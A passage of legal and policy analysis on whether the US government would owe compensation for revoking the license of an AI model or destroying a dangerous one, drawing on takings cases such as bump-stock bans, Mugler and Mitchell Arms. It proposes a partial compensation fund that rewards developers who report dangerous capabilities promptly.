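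In a second ruling in *The Modern Sportsman* (2026), Smith also allowed claims by a manufacturer, Slide Fire. The company says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $100 million in total. Smith also let it claim for patents that the ban had made useless and for the cost of destroying the devices.

These rulings only let the case continue. Smith had to assume that the owners' factual claims were true, and nobody has won any money yet. The ban was also unlawful, which an AI developer couldn't argue if Congress had clearly authorized the deletion and the danger was real. In 2020 another federal appeals court upheld Maryland's bump-stock ban, partly because owners didn't have to give the devices to the state or anyone else.

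Merrill's *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”* offers a way to reconcile much of this. He reads the Takings Clause as requiring payment when the government takes property to use it in a project. On that reading, the government would have to pay for a model it took over and ran, but not for one it destroyed as a danger.

The government would probably win a case about a model that demonstrably helped people make pathogens. Winning would be much harder if its evidence was weak, or if sealed custody would have protected the public just as well. Even a developer that won might have trouble proving what its model was worth, because few buyers would pay much for a model that nobody may lawfully run.

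### Models trained before the law

A law that makes every license revocable changes what a developer can reasonably expect. Anyone who trains a model after the law passes knows the license can be revoked, and investors can account for that risk. Congress can make this explicit, as it did when it let the government end certain fishing permits without compensation. In *Conti v. United States*, which PastPaperHero summarizes for students, a swordfish boat owner sued over a ban on his nets and lost.

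The question is harder for a model trained before the law took effect, because its owner needed no permission to run it. In *Mitchell Arms*, Schall drew a similar distinction between the rifle importer and United Nuclear, a company that had won a takings claim after the government blocked its mining on Indian land. United Nuclear's leases gave it the right to mine, whereas Mitchell's right to sell came only from its permits. A developer could argue that its right to run an older model came from owning it.

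The government could cite *Mugler* in response, since Kansas's brewers lost that case even though they had built their breweries when brewing was lawful. This argument is stronger the more dangerous the model is. It works for a model that can help start a pandemic, but less well for one that Congress banned merely because its training used too much computing power.

Lawmakers often avoid having to pay compensation by exempting existing property. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986, it let owners keep those they already had, and Smith believes it did so partly to avoid paying a large amount in compensation. An AI law could give older models a year or two to meet its standards, but it couldn't sensibly exempt the most dangerous ones.

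### Whether to pay anyway

Congress can compensate developers even where the Constitution doesn't require it. The best reason to do so is to encourage developers to report dangerous abilities in their models, which they usually learn about before anyone else. If reporting one means losing a model worth billions, they have a strong incentive to stop looking for them, or to keep quiet and fight any order in court.

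The US Department of Agriculture faces the same problem with bird flu. When it destroys an infected flock, it pays the farmer for the birds that were still alive, but generally not for those the disease had already killed. This gives farmers a financial reason to report outbreaks early. Compensation would also be fairer to a developer that followed every rule and lost its model because officials were wrong.

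The main objection to compensation is that taxpayers would be paying companies for creating a danger, which would encourage more of them to take the risk. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and would earn $600 million if it turned out safe, but there is a 20% chance that the government will have to destroy it. Without compensation, the developer can expect to lose $20 million (an 80% chance of gaining $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $500 million), so it shouldn't train the model. If the government refunds the training cost, the developer can expect to gain $80 million and will go ahead. Taxpayers would pay an average of $100 million for a project that wasn't worth the risk.

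Having to pay compensation might also make officials hesitate. An agency that had to find $500 million before deleting a model could find reasons to wait, much as NRC staff worried about the cost of shutting down Davis-Besse. A fund that licensed developers paid into would reduce that pressure and spare taxpayers. The agency could leave valuations to an arbitrator, as the pesticide law in *Monsanto* did.

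A narrower scheme seems better than full compensation. The fund could repay part of the training cost, but no lost profits, to developers that had done the required tests and reported the fault promptly. Developers that hid a bad result would get nothing. In the example, any payment below $100 million would still leave the project unprofitable on average. But such a payment is much less than the developer could earn by hiding the fault and selling the model, so the scheme would work only alongside heavy penalties for concealment.
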